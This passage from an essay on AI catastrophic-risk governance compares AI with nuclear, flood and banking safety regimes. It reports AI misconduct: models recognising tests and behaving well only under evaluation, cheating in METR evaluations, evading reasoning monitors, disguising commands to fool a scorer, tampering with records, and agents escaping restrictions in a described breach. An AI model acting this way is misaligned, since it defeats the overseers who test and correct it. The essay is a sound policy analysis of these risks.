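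This is the least certain part of the argument, because engineers understand how a stuck valve can lead to a meltdown, while AI developers cannot always explain what their models do. Insurers would need much better incident data to set reliable premiums. Trout limits the proposal to losses that insurers can cover and does not offer it as a replacement for regulation. The lesson about financial incentives therefore still applies to a costly cyberattack, but not to a catastrophe that insurers could not pay for.

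### Acting before the first disaster

The Dutch set safety levels for their dikes after the 1953 flood, and American power companies founded INPO after Three Mile Island. An irreversible AI catastrophe would leave no comparable opportunity to improve safety afterward.

Waiting for a first disaster before making reforms is a poor strategy when disasters are rare, even if society would survive them. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance each year, and reforms after the first would cut that to 0.1%. Over 50 years, the expected number of disasters is 0.5 without the reforms and about 0.41 with them, because the reforms can't prevent the first disaster and a second was unlikely anyway. Halving the yearly chance from the start would reduce the expected number to 0.25.

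Early attempts to control nuclear technology are not encouraging. The physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep research on nuclear fission secret before anyone had built a bomb. One study in Hatz's review found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. After Hiroshima, governments seriously discussed putting dangerous nuclear work under international control but failed to agree. The asteroid survey and aviation's use of near misses are more hopeful precedents, although NASA had no industry to restrain and airlines had already learned from many crashes.

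Some AI disasters would be survivable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Governments could probably still pass laws afterwards. But Cotra expects future agents to hide their activity better, so governments should not count on another warning as clear as the Hugging Face breach. Even without a catastrophe, that breach has led OpenAI to isolate its tests more strictly and require more monitoring, but these are one company's decisions and it could reverse them.

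### Models that can recognise a test

AI models can respond to signs that they are being tested, whereas a faulty refinery gauge does not change its reading when an inspector arrives. This difference weakens the lesson that regulators should rely on measures specific to catastrophe.

Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see dangerous behaviour in only 1 of every 1,000 tests. Running ten times as many tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the real rate.

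Testers have already found signs of this problem. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading some monitoring of its reasoning. A good result is less reassuring when the model recognises the test, although recognition does not prove that the model behaved better because of it.

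Banks and saboteurs are closer comparisons to AI than refineries are, because a bank can choose assets that do well in a known stress test and an attacker can look for the weakest plant. Financial supervisors respond by varying their scenarios and keeping some details secret, and nuclear regulators use mock attacks. AI testers could likewise vary their tests, make them resemble real work, and keep checking a model after its release.

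They would also need records that the model can't alter. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran. The trials were small, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, but the same methods could mislead a human reviewer.

### A few developers and overlapping tests

Britain's FSA had to oversee thousands of firms, whereas a few developers build frontier AI. One AI evaluation can also reveal several kinds of danger. OpenAI designed its July tests to measure hacking ability, but they also showed that its agents would cooperate without permission and tamper with records. A team that tests models for crime prevention can therefore learn something about loss of control, so work on one risk is less likely to crowd out work on another than it was in finance.

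But concentration leaves evaluators dependent on the companies. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary. Kolt and colleagues add that a fault in a widely used model can spread to every product built on it, so many services could fail together, as banks with similar assets did in 2008. The number of developers may also grow, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. And ministers and senior officials also have to deal with AI's effects on jobs, schools and privacy, which could still leave them less time for catastrophic risk.

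### Whether AI catastrophe is a tail risk

Some experts consider an AI catastrophe speculative, and others think it is too likely to count as a tail risk. Naam's data somewhat support the first view, because slower progress in real work makes forecasts of imminent superintelligence less credible. Kierans and colleagues, who favour learning from nuclear liability, accept that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe are less clear for AI than for nuclear energy.

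The computer scientist Stuart Russell told an audience in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as people's inability to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face breach partly met that definition because the agents escaped their restrictions for days, but OpenAI began stopping them after it noticed. Amodei's and Cotra's warnings concern the next 6 to 12 months.

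If the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe were 10%, there would be a 65% chance of at least one within ten years. An official could expect to see one during her career, so rarity would no longer explain why she neglected the risk. Mistaken confidence could still explain it, as it did among bank supervisors. If the risk is very small, she would have much the same career incentives as officials who deal with other rare disasters, and the main question would be whether the expected harm justifies the cost of prevention.

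Whether people need to agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe depends on the safety measure. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and an incident-reporting system costing $50 million a year would halve its likelihood. The system would be worthwhile if the yearly chance of catastrophe were above 1 in 10,000. A slowdown in development that also halved the likelihood, but cost $50 billion a year, would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 1 in 10. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 5 should therefore both support the reporting system, though they would disagree about the slowdown. These figures are only illustrative, and there are no records for AI like the Dutch tide records that could be used to estimate how much a safety measure would reduce the risk.

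### Lessons that survive, weaken or fail

| Lesson from the historical cases | Verdict for AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse small failures together | Survives | OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the breach, but the company did not connect them in time. |
| Give catastrophic risk its own staff and mandate | Survives | The staff also need legal powers, which most AI bodies lack. |
| Prepare emergency powers in advance | Survives | Capabilities grow within months, and agents can act within hours. |
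| Expect banks and attackers to adapt to oversight | Survives | AI models can also recognise tests and tamper with records. |
| Measure catastrophic risk separately from routine harm | Weakens | A good test result may not predict behaviour in real use. |
| Stop routine work from crowding out catastrophe prevention | Weakens | Regulators' main shortage may be authority, and one evaluation can cover several harms. |
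| Use a simple, fixed backstop rule | Weakens | Rapid progress can soon make a threshold obsolete. |
| Make companies pay for the risk through liability and insurance | Weakens | It works only for losses that insurers can estimate and cover. |
| Estimate the chance of catastrophe from failure data | Fails for now | Nobody knows how often a precursor would lead to a catastrophe. |
| Reform after the first disaster | Fails if the disaster is irreversible | There would be no later opportunity to apply the lesson. |
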